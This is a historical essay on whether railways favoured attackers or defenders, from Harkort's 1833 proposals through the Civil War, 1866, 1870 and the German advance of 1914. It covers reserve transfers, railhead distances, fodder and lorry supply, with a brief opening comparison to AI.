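# How railways came to favour the defender in 1914, and what that suggests about AI

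## How armies used railways, and why defenders might gain

Railways were the main means of moving large armies over land in the First World War (1914–1918). European governments had laid track partly with war in mind, and according to Ham's *War by train timetable*, the continent's network grew from 105,000 km in 1870 to 290,000 km in 1914. General staffs, the officers who planned wars in peacetime, valued this network chiefly because it would bring their own armies to the frontier fast enough to strike first. But once fighting began in the west, trains did much to stop the attack. They brought French troops to the threatened part of the line in September 1914, and for most of the next four years they carried reinforcements to whichever sector the enemy assaulted. Gavin's *Crisis Instability and Preemption* compares the railways of 1914 with cyber weapons. Artificial intelligence also shortens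 preparation for whoever uses it, which raises a similar question about whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

Before any army had fought with railways, people disagreed about whether they would help the attacker or the defender. Pratt (1915), in *The Rise of Rail-Power in War and Conquest*, records that in 1830 a British regiment travelled 34 miles in two hours on the new Liverpool and Manchester Railway, a journey of two days on foot. Three years later the Westphalian industrialist Friedrich Harkort proposed a line along the right bank of the Rhine, arguing that it would let Prussia bring a strong force to any crossing point before a French attack had time to develop. Others feared that the same speed would help an invader. One German writer imagined a hundred thousand Frenchmen suddenly arriving in Germany's valleys one spring morning, and a French general foresaw a German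 army reaching the frontier just as suddenly. A Berlin pamphlet of 1836 claimed that troops would get there sooner if they marched. Harkort and those who feared invasion could both be right, because he was thinking about moving troops in the days after an attack begins and they were thinking about the days before it.

By 1914 most general staffs had come to favour attack. *The Cult of the Offensive* (Van Evera, 1984) collects their statements. Alfred von Schlieffen, who drew up the German plan for war with France, declared that "Attack is the best defense", and Joseph Joffre, who commanded the French army in 1914, said that it no longer knew any other law than the offensive. Friedrich von Bernhardi, a German general and popular author, granted that defence was the stronger form of fighting but thought attack far superior in the conduct of a war as a whole. He added that the larger armies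 grew, the longer a defender would take to respond, because of "the difficulty of moving masses", a claim about transport that the war would test.

Van Evera probably makes the belief look more uniform than it was. According to Stevenson's *The Military History of the First World War* (2014), many military chiefs privately expected a war of at least eighteen months, not the short one described in public rhetoric. They still planned to attack.

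Scholars still disagree about whether railways shifted the offence–defence balance towards the attacker or the defender, because they focus on different uses of trains. The balance is how much an attacker must spend or risk to succeed, relative to what the defender must spend to stop the attack. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly of a book by the political scientist Keir Lieber lists railways with tanks as possible offensive technologies, since railways moved more men and matériel and cut the time an army needed to mobilise. Van Evera's *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) groups railways with the machine gun, among the inventions that strengthened defenders.

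### The two sides and the shape of the front

In August 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary (the Central Powers) went to war against France, Russia and Britain (the Allies). With enemies on both sides, Germany planned to send most of its army west, beat France quickly, and then carry the troops back across Germany to face Russia. This seemed possible because Russia would take longer to mobilise. According to Porte's *Transports ferroviaires et automobiles*, France and Germany could each bring their armies up to wartime strength in under two weeks, while Russia needed more than a month just to carry its mobilised men to their depots.

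France had fortified its short border with Germany, so the German right wing was to swing through Belgium and attack the French from the north. The French attacked in the east, lost heavily, and fell back along with the small British force beside them. By early September the front ran north-west from Switzerland to the fortress of Verdun and then west to near Paris. There the French and British counter-attacked, in the First Battle of the Marne, and the Germans withdrew. Over the next two months the line extended north to the sea. Stevenson puts the length of the opposing trench systems at 475 miles and points out that they lay between two great railway systems. The Germans held the one running from the coast through Lille towards the Ardennes and Metz, and the Allies held the one running from the Channel ports through Amiens and Paris to Nancy.

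A division in 1914 had roughly 12,000 to 18,000 men. A corps was usually two divisions with supporting troops, and several corps made up an army. Reserves are troops whom a commander has kept out of the front line, or withdrawn from a quiet sector, and can send where they are needed.

### Three uses of a railway in war

Armies first needed trains before any fighting began. Mobilisation meant calling up reservists and equipping units for war, and concentration then meant carrying those units to their starting positions near the frontier. The work was slow by civilian standards. According to *Railroads Mobilization*, an account of the German system, the standard military train had 110 axles and a capacity of 600 tons, with up to forty men or eight horses in a freight car, and averaged 30 km an hour on major lines. Its companion, *Railroads During Mobilization*, says the timetable usually gave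 a corps twenty trains a day, so a corps with all its columns took seven days on average to assemble. Some corps had priority and used thirty or forty trains a day. After leaving the train, troops often had to march another 50 km or more.

Planners focused most on this stage, but speed here helps only the faster side. Prussia mobilised faster than France in 1870, and many officers took that war as their model. By 1914 France's railways were as good as Germany's, and its army was almost as large and mobilised about as quickly, so two large armies reached the same frontier at nearly the same time.

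The second use was supply, which lasted throughout the war. Food, fodder and shells travelled by train to the railhead, the last station an army's supply trains could reach. Beyond it everything moved by road, mostly drawn by horses. Porte counts just 75 motor vehicles in the French army's official inventory in July 1914. Ian Brown's article on logistics for the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online describes this chain once it was settled. By early 1916 the British sent each division a daily "pack" of twenty rail wagons. Workers at the base ports loaded fifteen of these, staff at a regulating station further forward added the other five, and a train carrying packs for two divisions reached a railhead each day. Five of the twenty wagons held food for the men and nine held forage and oats for the animals, with ammunition sent in addition.

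In *Railroad Generalship*, a study of the American Civil War, Gabel (1997) writes that it was often easier to bring troops and supplies hundreds of miles by rail to the railhead than to move them a few miles beyond it by road, so armies piled up there "like water behind a dam". A commander who wanted to advance had to leave the place where the army was best fed and easiest to reinforce.

The third use was to move troops between sectors during a campaign. This required lateral lines (*rocades* in French), which ran roughly parallel to the front, whereas mobilisation and supply depended mainly on lines running towards it. Before the Marne, Joffre moved divisions by rail from the Vosges and Lorraine to the Paris region. Harkort had described this use of railways in 1833. A defender has more to gain from it than from the other uses, because a defender cannot know in advance where the attack will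 come.

### Short routes and quick routes

An army inside a curved or divided front has shorter distances to cover between sectors than the enemy outside it, which helps it shift troops quickly. Soldiers had long called this advantage "interior lines"; the enemy outside has "exterior lines". Germany had interior lines in the war as a whole, with France on one side and Russia on the other. Porte credits the Germans with using that position skilfully for four years, moving units between France, Russia, the Balkans and Italy.

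The shape of the Western Front did not clearly favour either side, because each had the shorter way round one of the line's two bends. The French were inside the bend at Verdun, and once the front had reached the sea, the Germans were inside the bend near Noyon, north-east of Paris.

Antoine-Henri Jomini, a general of the Napoleonic wars and the best-known theorist of interior lines, defined them in *The Art of War* by whether a general can concentrate and manoeuvre the whole force "in a shorter period of time" than the enemy needs to oppose it. When everyone walked, fewer miles meant fewer days. With railways, a side with a longer route but better track could arrive first. In September 1863, Gabel notes, a Confederate corps of 12,000 men went about 800 miles by rail on interior lines in about twelve days. Shortly afterwards, 25,080 Union soldiers went 1,200 miles round the outside in about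 the same time, because the Union had better railways.

### How soon a reserve corps arrives

A rough formula shows what governs the race. Suppose a corps fills N trains, the line can carry c trains a day, the distance is D kilometres, and a train covers v kilometres a day. The trains leave at even intervals, so the last one departs about N/c days after the first, and it then takes D/v days to make the journey. The whole corps has arrived after about

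T = N/c + D/v days.

If a defender's reserve corps fills 109 trains and the line carries 40 a day, dispatching them all takes 2.7 days. Running day and night at 25 km an hour, the last train covers 400 km in another 0.7 days, so the whole move takes about 3.4 days. An attacker who marches 20 km a day covers about 68 km in that time. Marching the 400 km at the same pace would take the reserve corps twenty days.

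The first troops of the corps arrive after sixteen hours, and half of the corps is there after about two days. These early arrivals can plug a gap, but they are less useful for an attack that needs the whole corps.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Case | Days until the whole corps arrives | Distance an attacker marches meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 109 trains, 40 a day, 400 km | 3.4 | 68 km |
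| The same, but 800 km | 4.1 | 81 km |
| The same, but 140 trains | 4.2 | 83 km |
| The same, but a 50 km march after leaving the train | 5.9 | 118 km |
| The same, but 20 trains a day | 6.1 | 122 km |

Doubling the distance costs the defender less than a day. Halving the number of trains a day costs nearly three. The number of trains that a line and its stations can handle therefore counts for far more than the length of the route, which is how the Union could overcome its longer way round in 1863. (The row with 140 trains is closer to a German corps with all its columns, at twenty trains a day for seven days.)

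Several of these assumptions favour the defender. Forty trains a day was the pace of a priority movement. The formula leaves out the time a commander needs to notice the danger and decide, and the time needed to pull a corps out of the line, march it to a station and gather empty trains. It also assumes that the track is intact and that the stations at the far end can unload trains as fast as they arrive. Other assumptions favour the attacker, who here marches 20 km every day without resting or meeting resistance. Against a defended position, the attacker might advance only 2 km a day, or about 7 km in 3.4 days.

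An attacker can also send reserves by train, but only as far as the railhead. If the fighting has moved 100 km past it, the same corps on an equally good line must march for another five days and arrives after 8.4 days instead of 3.4. That march accounts for the defender's whole advantage in this example. The advantage should therefore be large in a deep invasion and small on a static front, where both sides have railheads close behind their trenches. On a static front, the attacker can even have the advantage at first, because it chose the place and brought up troops beforehand. The defender's railways give it an advantage only once the attackers have advanced on foot, away from their own railways.

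### Hauling supplies beyond the railhead

The same gap between rail and road affected an army's supply of food and ammunition. In *The Schlieffen War Plan*, a thesis on German logistics, Petersen (2008) puts the needs of a German corps at nearly 300 tons a day and the normal march of supply wagons at twelve miles (about 20 km). One standard 600-ton train every second day was enough to supply a corps at its railhead.

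If the corps is 100 km further on, a wagon needs five days to reach it and five to return, so it delivers one load every ten days. To receive 300 tons a day, the corps needs enough wagons to carry ten days' tonnage, or 3,000 tons, always on the road, half going forward full and half returning empty. The six-mule wagon that Gabel describes carried 1.5 tons, so a single corps would need 2,000 wagons and 12,000 animals. At 50 km it would need half as many. Davie makes the same point in *Efficiency of transport on Military Roads*, where a fleet that delivers half its load at two days' march delivers only a tenth of its load at ten days' march.

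That sum leaves out what the animals eat. The German First Army, the outermost army in the march through Belgium, had 84,000 horses, which by Petersen's figures needed nearly two million pounds of fodder a day, or about 24 pounds (11 kg) each. At that ration a team of six eats over 1,400 pounds on the ten-day round trip, close to half of the wagon's 3,000-pound load. If the teams have to live off their own loads, the corps needs some 3,800 wagons and 23,000 animals to receive its 300 tons. At about 210 km from the railhead, a team would eat its whole load on the way out. Gabel's own ratio, in which a ton of forage takes a loaded wagon 333 miles, gives a smaller share, about a quarter of the load at 100 km. But on this ration that ratio fits a team that covers some 24 miles a day, and slower teams eat more per mile. Davie cites a working limit of 100 miles (160 km) from the railhead for horse-drawn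 armies, which roughly fits these figures.

Feeding the horses had become a bigger problem by 1914. According to *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses*, the German army went to war with about one horse for every four men in 1870 and one for every three in 1914. Its planners made no special provision for fodder.

Even this version leaves out some of the attacker's difficulties. Infantry and guns were marching on the same roads as the wagons, horses went lame, and axles broke. Most importantly, it treats the corps as stationary. A wagon that covers 20 km a day can never catch a corps that marches 20 km a day, so an army advancing at full pace lives on what it carries and what it finds until it halts or its wagons make forced marches.

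The calculation overstates the invader's difficulty, because an army can find a good deal of what it needs locally. Book and Sword's *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, a discussion of the historian Martin van Creveld's study of army supply, notes that the Germans who invaded France in 1914 took most of their food from the countryside. A farming district in August also has hay and oats, though seldom enough for tens of thousands of horses passing down the same few roads. Shells could not be foraged and had to come from the rear. An invader's railhead could also move forward if engineers repaired the line behind the advance. The 300 tons are therefore best read as an upper figure for what had to come from the rear.

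### The claim, in two parts

The belief that railways favoured the defender in 1914 combines two separate claims.

One argument is that defenders can reinforce a threatened sector by rail faster than attackers can exploit a success there. Van Evera states it most clearly, and gives two reasons why invaders could not simply use the defender's railways: track gauges differed between states, and defenders wrecked their lines as they retreated. Gauges changed at the Russian border, but Germany, Belgium and France all used standard gauge. In Belgium and France, the argument therefore depends on demolition and on how quickly German engineers could repair the damage.

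The claim also depends on troops already at the point of attack holding out, or at least falling back slowly, for the three to six days that a corps takes to arrive. Rifles, machine guns and quick-firing artillery gave them much of that time in 1914. Cases in which reserves arrived by train before the attacker broke through would support the claim. Breaking through here means passing through the whole depth of a defended position into open country, not just capturing its front trenches. Cases in which attackers were failing before the trains came in, or broke through although the trains ran on time, would count against the claim.

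The other claim is that attackers weaken as they get farther from their railheads. This can happen even if the defender brings up no reinforcements, because an invader may run short of shells and fodder while pursuing an enemy who only retreats. Reinforcements can also help the defender when the attacker has not weakened in this way, as when a well-supplied attacker on a short advance keeps meeting fresh divisions. If the claim about railheads is right, attacks should lose force with distance from the railhead, even against weak resistance, and regain it when engineers bring the railhead forward.

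## The American Civil War and the wars of 1866 and 1870

First Bull Run illustrated both parts of the claim. It was the first large battle of the American Civil War (1861–1865), between the United States government (the Union) and the breakaway Southern states (the Confederacy). In July 1861 a Union army under Irwin McDowell marched from Alexandria, near Washington, to attack P. G. T. Beauregard's Confederates at Manassas, Virginia. Troops from a second Confederate army, under Joseph E. Johnston, came from the Shenandoah Valley to the west on the Manassas Gap Railroad and arrived in time to help defeat the attack. Gabel treats the battle as an early sign that an army at a railhead could often get help before an enemy who relied on wagons could destroy it.

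McDowell's beaten army fell back to Washington, where trains could bring it new men and stores. The Confederates did not pursue, which would have meant leaving their railhead and hauling everything by wagon. Gabel sees the same pattern through much of the war. The loser retreated towards its supplies while the winner moved away from its own, so victories in battle seldom brought larger gains, and railways may have lengthened the war by making it harder to destroy an army. The lack of pursuit after Bull Run does not prove this on its own, because an inexperienced army might not have pursued anyway.

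Supply figures from later in the war show more clearly how dependence on the railhead limited an army's movement. By early 1863 the Union's main army in Virginia was at Falmouth, opposite Fredericksburg, where eighty railway cars brought it about 800 tons of supplies a day. To advance beyond Falmouth it would have needed 400 to 800 wagons a day, and much of the fighting in Virginia took place close by. Union offensives elsewhere also kept to railways and navigable rivers, so the Confederates could usually predict where the next one would come and where they would need reserves. Armies without rail or river supply could march deep into enemy country but could not stay there, and Gabel counts the Confederate invasions that ended at Antietam and Gettysburg as raids of this kind.

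### The longer way round in 1863

In September 1863 the Confederates moved James Longstreet's corps by rail from Virginia to northern Georgia, where it joined Braxton Bragg's army and helped it win the Battle of Chickamauga. The Union then sent a larger force by rail from Virginia to its defeated army at Chattanooga, cancelling out the Confederates' advantage of interior lines. Measured in men multiplied by miles, the Union's transfer was roughly three times as large and took about the same time.

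Good organisation accounted for much of the difference. President Lincoln and his advisers met on 23 September to discuss the Union move, and the first troops boarded their trains on the 25th. A private company, the Baltimore and Ohio Railroad, planned the move and made the arrangements with five other railways. The Confederacy had 9,000 miles of track to the Union's 20,000 and lacked the factories to maintain it. Until February 1865, it also let civilian managers decide when military traffic moved. If the two sides' railways had been equally good, the Confederates' shorter route would still have saved them time.

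In both transfers, the railway helped the army that had a working line behind it, whether or not that army was defending its own country. Bragg was defending Georgia, but he used Longstreet's men to attack. The Union troops at Chattanooga were invaders, and the railway let them recover from a defeat deep in enemy territory.

### An invader who rebuilt the railway

In 1864 William T. Sherman showed that an attacker could sometimes bring such a line forward as he advanced. His Union army of 100,000 men and 35,000 animals marched from Chattanooga to Atlanta, supplied by a single track running 473 miles back to Louisville. Sherman estimated that the track did the work of 36,800 wagons and 220,800 mules. Construction crews laid 75 miles of new track and built eleven major bridges during the campaign, and supply trains reached Atlanta one day after the troops.

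Confederate raiders could not cut Sherman's railway for long. *Prussian Absorption of U.S. Lessons in the Military Uses of Railroads* (Kelley, 2022) reports that 4,000 cavalrymen sent against the line in August wrecked only two miles of track, two bridges and two water tanks, and that Union crews repaired the damage within days. This supports the claim about railheads, because Sherman kept up the attack by moving his railhead forward. It also shows that distance from home did not set a fixed limit on an advance.

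It helped Sherman that his army outnumbered the defenders throughout and advanced slowly, covering about 100 miles between May and early July, or less than two miles a day. Railway repair crews could match that pace, but they could hardly have kept up with an army marching 20 km (about 12 miles) a day.

The defenders of Atlanta depended on trains too, because a railhead is a strong place to defend only while the track behind it stays open. Four railways met in the city, and Sherman already held one of them. Cavalry raids on the others did too little damage, so he sent most of his infantry around the city to the south to cut the remaining lines, and the Confederates left on 1 September.

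### Prussia against Austria, 1866

Prussian officers at first thought of railways much as Harkort did. Kelley writes that in the 1850s the general staff regarded trains mainly as a means of defence, useful for reinforcing threatened sectors and keeping the frontier fortresses in touch with one another. When Prussia tried to use them in a confrontation with Austria in 1850, troops were separated from their equipment and battalions shuttled between stations where they found no food. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857 and whose nephew held the post in 1914, made rail movement part of the plans for attack.

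As war with Austria approached, Moltke compared how quickly the two sides could assemble their armies in his *Memorandum on a Possible War between Prussia and Austria* of April 1866. Prussia could use five railways to concentrate its army along the Saxon and Bohemian border in 25 days. Austria had one line into Bohemia, now the western part of the Czech Republic, and would need 45 days to assemble 200,000 men. Moltke argued that success depended essentially on Berlin deciding to go to war before Vienna did.

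Austria began gathering its troops on 21 April, about three weeks before Prussia, but Prussia still finished first. Between 16 May and 5 June, Prussian trains carried 197,000 soldiers, 55,000 horses and 5,300 wagons to the frontier area. Austria was slowed by its single line and by where it stationed its regiments. Because the government feared revolts among its many peoples, it kept regiments away from their home provinces, and men had to cross the empire to join them.

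The Prussians entered Bohemia in late June and defeated the main Austrian army at Königgrätz on 3 July, losing about 9,000 men to Austria's 24,000. Railways had let Prussia choose where to fight, because the Austrians could not gather enough troops to beat the three Prussian armies one at a time as they crossed the border. In the battle, the Prussian breech-loading rifle, which fired about four times as fast as a muzzle-loader, mattered at least as much as the railways.

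Supply went far worse than concentration. Contractors and officers rushed goods forward without asking whether anyone at the other end could unload them, and railway companies, as Pratt describes, took no responsibility for the unloading. Full wagons blocked the stations near the front, and other stations ran short of empty ones. Moltke had taken his railway expert into the field, which left no one in Berlin to sort out the traffic. Bakers in Berlin kept baking bread for the First Army, and it rotted at the frontier. By the end of the war, some 18,000 tons of provisions had gone to waste in railway wagons.

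Prussia got away with this because the fighting lasted only seven weeks and used little ammunition, about seven cartridges for each infantryman in Bohemia. Food was a greater problem. Moltke let the army take what it could find locally, but the retreating Austrians had left little. On the evening of his victory at Königgrätz, he ordered a day's rest instead of a pursuit. Kelley suspects hunger was one reason, since many of the troops had fought all day without eating, though they also had thousands of wounded to collect.

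### Prussia against France, 1870

Four years later Prussia and its German allies concentrated their armies even faster. Between 24 July and 3 August 1870, by Pratt's count, 1,200 trains on nine lines carried 350,000 men, 87,000 horses and 8,400 guns and vehicles towards France, an average of about twelve trains a day on each line. One train took ninety hours over a journey planned for forty, but the armies were ready to cross the frontier within three weeks of the order to mobilise.

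Historians disagree about how much Prussia's victory over France owed to railways. *The Franco-Prussian War* (2009), drawing on the historian Michael Howard, gives them a key role because the Prussians kept their rail system in order while the French system soon fell into confusion. Van Creveld doubts that railways decided the war and considers the French network "actually better than the German one" (quoted in Weapons and Warfare).

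The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. HistoryNet reports that four-fifths of the French network had double track, and that French railways carried some 300,000 men to the front in the first three weeks with only two accidents. But units failed to turn up when their trains were ready, so some trains left half empty and others carried a mix of regiments. On arrival, men sat in their carriages because no one had told them where to go. France had planned to invade Germany but could not assemble enough troops. The Germans had a worse network but assembled their armies first because they administered it better. This gives some support to Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace*, which questions the habit of sorting inventions into those that favour attack and those that favour defence.

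Van Creveld's second reason for doubt is that distance from the railhead did the Germans little harm in the first weeks of the invasion. German infantrymen fired an average of 56 cartridges each in the whole war, slightly fewer than a soldier carried at the start. Each field gun fired 199 shells, only 42 more than its initial supply. Food came largely from the French countryside, where the harvest was ripe. On its 200-mile march from Metz to the river Loing, south of Paris, the Second Army needed about 6,500 tons of food and fodder and passed through districts holding some 100,000 tons of flour and as much fodder.

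That was fortunate for them, because the supply system had jammed again. Stores sent after the troops blocked the lines back to Cologne and Frankfurt, and on 5 September 2,322 loaded wagons stood idle on five lines with enough food to keep the Second Army for 26 days. The First Army began the war with 2,000 road vehicles and had only twenty available by 17 October. According to Christian Wolmar, a railway historian quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *War and distance*, the Germans had planned for a war near the border, fought on their own railways, and had even prepared to give up much of the Rhineland.

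Once the German armies advanced into France in 1870, fortresses blocked the railway lines they needed for supplies, even where troops could march round them. Toul held out until 25 September and Strasbourg until the 28th. French engineers had also destroyed bridges and tunnels in the Marne valley, so the railway did not reach the armies outside Paris until late November. German railway troops took 48 days to lay 22 miles of track near Metz, whereas Sherman's crews had once laid 25 miles in seven and a half days during the American Civil War. Autumn rain then undermined the new German track.

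The delay mattered once the Germans stopped to besiege Paris. They began to surround the city in September with some 200,000 men. These troops could no longer feed themselves by moving on to new farms, and the French had stripped the surrounding country. Trains from Germany brought barely half of what the besiegers needed. Moltke ordered up heavy guns on 9 September, but they could not be brought by road and had to wait for the railway. The weakness that the claim about railheads predicts appeared in 1870, but only after the Germans had won the most important battles.

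The war of 1870 hardly tested whether good railways could help a defender bring reserves to a threatened sector. By early September the Germans had shut one French field army inside Metz and captured the other at Sedan, so France had few trained reserves left to send.

### The lesson that planners took

Generals remembered the wars of 1866 and 1870 mainly for their opening weeks. In 1843 Moltke had argued that money spent on railways did more "for national defense" than money spent on new fortresses. He later valued railways for the initiative they gave. Geographical Imaginations quotes him as saying that Prussians were so convinced of the value of the initiative that "we prefer the building of railways to that of fortresses". He added that one more line across the country saved two days in gathering an army. Around 1877 the Russian war minister called railways "the strongest and most decisive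 element of war" and wanted to match the enemy's network whatever it cost. General Bonnal, a leading French theorist, predicted in *La Guerre Prochaine* (1906) that the next war would be decided less than a month after it began.

Planners had good reason to fear a late start, because in 1866 and again in 1870 the side that concentrated its troops faster won the first great battles. But they mistakenly treated the supply failures in those wars as faults of management. The Prussian general staff's official history of the 1866 war described the rail concentration in detail but left out what the trains did afterwards. The staff did study the failures of both wars, and in 1871 and 1872 Germany created a permanent railway battalion and a new authority over military traffic. Better management could clear a blocked station, but it could not shorten the distance to an army that had marched 100 km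 beyond it. By 1914 armies also used far more shells than in 1870, which added to the supplies that had to cover that distance.

Germany's head start was also disappearing. France reorganised its military railways after its defeat. Under its 1913 war plan, each main double-track line to the frontier was to carry 56 pairs of trains a day, whereas each German line had carried about a dozen trains a day in 1870.

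## The German advance beyond its railheads, August to September 1914

Germany had lost its head start but still hoped to beat France quickly by marching through Belgium, round the French fortresses. Alexander von Kluck's First Army, about 250,000 strong, had the longest march, on the outside of the turn. Karl von Bülow's Second Army marched beside it. Both armies left the German railways around Aachen, close to the Belgian and Dutch borders. Beyond that point, shells, new guns and spare parts had to follow them over Belgian track and then by road. The armies needed new guns and parts because, as Book and Sword explains, modern artillery firing high explosive could smash enemy guns, which earlier cannon had rarely done.

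Historians disagree about how much this mattered. Petersen argues that poor supply arrangements doomed the German plan. Van Creveld thought supply was a serious weakness but not the reason for the defeat on the Marne.

### The bottleneck at Liège

Schlieffen had intended the First Army and part of the Second to cross the southern Netherlands, north of the river Meuse, and use the Dutch railways. The younger Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1906, dropped this part of the plan. He wrote in 1911 that "a hostile Holland at our back could have disastrous consequences" for the advance.

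His decision left both armies with a corridor only twelve miles (19 km) wide. By Petersen's count, nearly 600,000 men had to pass through it with their horses and equipment. The Belgian city of Liège stood in the way, surrounded by a ring of modern forts. Four railways met there, so the Germans could not send supply trains into central Belgium until they held it. They attacked on 5 August, before their main armies had finished assembling, and entered the city two days later. Infantry assaults on the forts failed with heavy casualties, and the Germans had to bring up very large siege guns. The last forts fell on 16 August.

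Petersen, following the historian Paul Kennedy, blames the Dutch decision for much of the supply trouble that followed. It does not seem to have cost the Germans much time. According to *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914*, Schlieffen's schedule required the First Army to pass Brussels by 23 August. On that day it was already fighting the British at Mons, some 55 km further on. (Terence Zuber has argued since 1999 that Schlieffen's scheme was never Germany's actual war plan, a dispute that *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011* describes. The schedule is still a fair measure of what a German staff officer thought possible.)

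The bottleneck did more harm on the roads. A typical corps had 44,600 men, 16,250 horses and 2,550 vehicles, and the historian John Keegan estimated that it filled 29 km of road. Troops could march at most 32 km in a day, so the tail of the column was still near its starting point when the head stopped for the night. Moltke put more than one corps on the same road, and the army never resolved the resulting confusion. Wagons supplying the leading corps had to get past the whole corps behind it.

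Armies had also become heavier. *The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* lists four vehicles and 20 horses for an infantry battalion of 1866–1870, and 15 vehicles and 48 horses for one in 1914. Four of the added vehicles were field kitchens, which helped men march all day and eat in the evening, but the kitchens took up road space and their horses needed feeding.

A route through the Netherlands would have given the right wing more roads and at least one more railway. But the Dutch could have blown up their bridges, as the Belgians did, and Germany would have needed troops to guard against the Dutch army. It is hard to say whether the right wing would have been better supplied.

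### Repairing the Belgian railways

The Belgians, and later the French and British, destroyed track and bridges as they retreated. Schlieffen had foreseen the demolitions and named some of those that caused the worst delays in 1914. Van Creveld found that the damage was worse overall than the Germans had expected, but much lighter in the areas that the First and Second Armies crossed.

Germany had far more men for this work than in 1870. *The backbone of total war trains in WW1* (2017), a popular account, puts the railway battalions at 26,000 men. *Strategic Movement by Rail in 1914*, by Raúl M., reproduces a 1935 military abstract that gives a figure of over 30,000 men for the companies that repaired and ran lines in occupied territory.

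Mending the track did not restore a line's full capacity. Most of the captured locomotives were outdated, and German engines could not burn Belgian coal properly. Much of the track also lacked modern signals, so it could carry fewer trains a day because each had to keep well clear of the one ahead. The same shortcomings would have slowed any German attempt to shift corps from one wing to the other through Belgium.

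The Germans seem to have counted on four lines to supply the five armies of their right wing. One line ran through Liège, Louvain, Brussels and Cambrai, and served both the First Army and the right of the Second. Even so, van Creveld concluded that enough trains got through. Each army needed at least six a day and received them, even where three armies shared a line.

A rough check supports this. An army of 250,000 men had between five and six corps, each needing 300 tons a day, so it needed at most 1,800 tons a day. Three full standard trains could carry that, so six would have been ample unless many ran half empty. Van Creveld could not find out how full the trains were, how many passed through Belgium in all, or what state the stations were in. The progress of the railheads is therefore a better guide to how well the lines worked.

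### How far the right wing outran its trains

*The tempo of operations in the summer of 1914* traces the First Army's march in three stages:

| Dates | Stage | Distance | Average pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 August | Liège to Mons | 155 km | 22 km a day |
| 23–30 August | Mons to Cantigny, north of Paris | 165 km | 24 km a day |
| 30 August–5 September | Cantigny to the Marne (left wing) | 110 km | 18 km a day |

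The army covered about 430 km in twenty days despite fighting several battles on the way, close to the 22 km a day that German regulations laid down. It slowed in the last week, which the same account attributes to the scale of the fighting.

The two best-known figures for the distance to the railhead refer to the end of this march. The historian David Stahel wrote in 2009 that, just before the Battle of the Marne, the right-wing armies east of Paris were 100 km from the nearest railhead. Stevenson, in *Supply and Logistics in World War I*, puts the leading German divisions "up to 100 miles" (160 km) ahead of their railheads during the battle, without naming an army. Both figures can be right, because Stahel describes whole armies, Stevenson describes the divisions furthest forward, and the distance differed from army to army. According to van Creveld, all but one of the German armies had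 advanced too far from their railheads by the time of the battle.

These distances roughly show how fast the railhead moved. If it was 100 km behind the First Army on 5 September, it had advanced about 330 km from Liège in twenty days, or some 17 km a day. If it was 160 km behind, it had advanced 270 km, or 13 to 14 km a day. The army marched over 21 km a day, so the gap grew by roughly 5 to 8 km a day. At a steady rate, the gap would have been 35 to 55 km when the army reached Mons on 23 August, and 70 to 110 km a week later. In practice the railhead moved in jumps, stopping at a broken bridge and then advancing many kilometres when the bridge reopened. The estimate also assumes that the road and railway routes were equally long.

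Petersen writes that the Allies destroyed the railways faster than German engineers could repair them. That fits with the widening gap between the troops and their railheads, but the railheads still advanced 13 to 17 km a day, which was fast by the standards of the American Civil War and of 1870. They could hardly have moved so fast unless much of the Belgian track was intact or needed only light repairs, as van Creveld believed. The right wing outran its trains mainly because it marched so fast, and its commanders could not slow down without giving the French time to recover.

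### Feeding 84,000 horses

Weapons and Warfare gives the standard ration as 10 kg of feed per horse per day. At that rate, the 16,250 horses of a typical corps ate over 160 tons a day, more than half of the 300 tons the whole corps needed. If the horses could live off the land, the wagons from the railhead would have less than half as much to carry.

The German high command ordered its commanders to live off the land. Roads to the Great War's *Now all roads lead to France and heavy is the tread* (2020) cites van Creveld's judgement that the army had too many horses to supply from home in any case. The plan seemed well timed, because farmers had just brought in the harvest.

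There was probably enough fodder in the country as a whole. The First Army's 84,000 horses would have eaten about 17,000 tons in twenty days, and the districts that the German Second Army crossed on its way to the Loing in 1870 had held almost six times as much. But armies had grown much faster than the farms that fed them. In *The wheel that broke* (2023, first published 1977), Van Creveld notes that France's trained manpower rose from under 500,000 men in 1870 to over four million in 1914, while its population grew by less than 10 per cent. The First Army was also only one of several armies marching side by side, and men who marched over 20 km a day had little time to search farms or let their horses graze.

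Much of the grain was still green, and it made the horses ill. *No Arrangements to Feed any Horses* reports that some artillery horses died before crossing into Belgium. By the time the army reached the Marne, according to Roads to the Great War, most of the horses were too weak to keep up.

Few figures exist to test that statement. The historians who wrote Germany's official account in the 1920s could not find any cavalry division's records of sick or lost horses. Only the 22nd Infantry Division had kept count from the start of the campaign in Belgium, and Weapons and Warfare gives its losses as roughly 30 per cent, mostly from exhaustion and illness. An infantry division had 4,368 horses at full strength, so it would have lost about 1,300. Many of the survivors must have been in poor condition too, though figures from one division are not enough to judge how the rest fared.

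The guns and the cavalry suffered most. Artillery fell behind the infantry because its horses could not pull hard enough, and Petersen describes a cavalry division that had to leave the line because its horses were starving. Another cavalry unit halted two weeks into the offensive for lack of supplies and ammunition. Cavalry divisions often moved from one army to another, and each time they had to beg food and ammunition from the nearest corps, which was short itself. Without fit cavalry, commanders found it harder to locate the enemy, just when the French were moving troops towards Paris.

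The men were better off. They had what van Creveld called "hungry days", but they did not starve.

### Lorries

Moltke had held exercises that convinced him supply would be a problem, and before the war he created motor transport companies to supplement the German army's horses. According to *Trucks*, a description of these units, the usual column had seventeen lorries with trailers and carried 102 tons at an average of 30 km an hour. That was almost twice the load of a heavy horse-drawn column with 62 wagons.

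The lorry's main advantage was speed. A lorry column could drive 100 km from the railhead, unload and return within a day, while a horse-drawn column, covering 20 km a day, needed ten days. Because a lorry column also carried more, it could do the work of nearly twenty horse-drawn ones at that distance. In theory, three lorry columns, or 51 lorries, could have brought a corps its 300 tons a day, in place of some 2,000 mule wagons.

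Germany had too few lorries to make this the rule. Only 9,639 were registered in the whole country in 1914, and taking too many would have halted civilian transport. The army requisitioned about 2,000, in addition to the standard lorries it had subsidised private owners to keep ready. It mobilised 4,000 motor vehicles in all, but these included cars for higher staffs, and the lorries had to serve every army.

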